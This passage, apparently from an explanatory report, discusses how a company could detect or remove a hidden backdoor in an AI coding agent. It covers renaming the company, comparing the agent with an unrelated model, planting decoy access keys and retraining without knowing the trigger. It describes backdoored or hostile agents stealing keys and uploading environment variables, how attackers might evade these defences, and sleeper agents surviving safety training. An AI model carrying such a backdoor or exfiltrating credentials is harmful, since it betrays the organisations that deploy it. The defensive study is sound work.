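Norvane could also use the invented name all the time. A program would replace "Norvane" with "Calder" before any text reached Larkspur and change it back in the output. Krčo and colleagues tested a similar defence that used software to disguise a speaker's voice. The backdoor activated less often, but an attacker who expected the disguise could get around it. An attacker could likewise recognise Norvane by its part numbers or its customers' names.

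### Comparing with an unrelated model

The engineer could also give the same tasks to a model from another publisher. If only Larkspur tries to upload the settings file, the engineer should find out why. Two clean models may use different commands for the same job, so it makes more sense to compare which files they open and which servers they contact.

A simple comparison of code quality can miss a trigger that fits only a few users. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time and a Western open model 16% when given no description of the customer. The differences were more worrying when CrowdStrike added politically sensitive descriptions. For example, Western models almost always agreed to write code for Falun Gong, while DeepSeek-R1 often refused. Norvane should therefore check whether changing the company's name affects Larkspur more than it affects the other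 model.

The second model should have a different origin. CrowdStrike found that a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers had much the same biases, often stronger, so comparing those two models could have made the behaviour look normal. Even models from unrelated publishers could pick up the same backdoor if they were trained on the same poisoned web pages.

It isn't clear how many false alarms this method would raise, because nobody seems to have measured how often two clean agents disagree about which files and servers a task requires.

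### Decoy keys

A decoy key looks like a real access key but unlocks nothing, and it sets off an alarm when someone tries to use it. Norvane could put decoys in a project's settings and let Larkspur work on the project. The alarm depends on someone trying to use a stolen decoy, so nobody would need to know the trigger, recognise the payload or spot a disguised upload.

This works only if the decoy can leave the machine, so Norvane would have to run the trial with a network connection, using a project whose code it could accept being leaked. The project would still need Norvane's name and other realistic details to set off the backdoor.

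In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys against agents trying to steal records from a mock service. In two exploratory sessions, the service had a real leaked key as well as decoys, such as a fake backup file. The agent ignored the decoys and used the real key. Ghifiardi then put a decoy key where the real one had been, and a smaller model used it in 19 of 20 sessions. Norvane should therefore put decoys where an agent would expect to find real keys.

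The service cut off the agent in all 19 of those sessions. But removing the leaked key without adding a decoy also prevented every theft, so the decoy improved only detection. In a later test, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key used the decoy instead and lost its access. A harmless Larkspur could make the same mistake, so an attempt from Norvane's test machine to use the decoy might be innocent. An attempt from an unknown computer would be much more suspicious.

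Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a formula for a thief who picks one key at random from *r* real keys and *c* decoys. If the detector misses a stolen decoy with probability β, then:

chance of detection = *c* / (*r* + *c*) × (1 − β)

With one real key, three decoys and a 10% chance of a miss, the chance of detection is 67.5%. With only decoys, it is 90%. SilentCall uploaded all the environment variables at once, so it would have taken every decoy stored there. The formula doesn't apply if the thief can tell which keys are real. Chauhan and Revankar designed their system to stop prompt injection and did not consider malicious publishers or keys sent through tool calls.

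Decoys made from a simple template can have a telltale length or prefix. *PHANTOM* (2026) presents a system that tailors decoys to an organisation. Norvane could also use a different decoy on each machine, so that an alarm would show which machine it leaked from, though another program on that machine could have leaked it instead of the model.

If the alarm never goes off, that is only weak evidence that Larkspur is safe. The thief might wait months before using the key, or never use it. Nobody appears to have published a test of decoys against a model with a planted backdoor, either.

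### Retraining without knowing the trigger

Norvane could try to remove a backdoor that it can't find. The team that created the location and language triggers tested one way to do this. They planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the model to behave normally when that trigger appeared. They hoped this would also remove the original backdoor.

The first step, planting the second backdoor, was enough to erase the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. The researchers measured the effect of the second step in 40 runs. In 35 of those, the original payload then appeared on fewer than 5% of triggered tests. When a model had several original backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them. All these experiments used one model with 8 billion parameters.

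Krčo and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on clean speech removed their voice backdoor. But Anthropic's sleeper agents survived standard safety training, so retraining doesn't always work. The researchers could check whether retraining had worked because they knew the triggers, whereas Norvane could only repeat the tests that had found nothing before.
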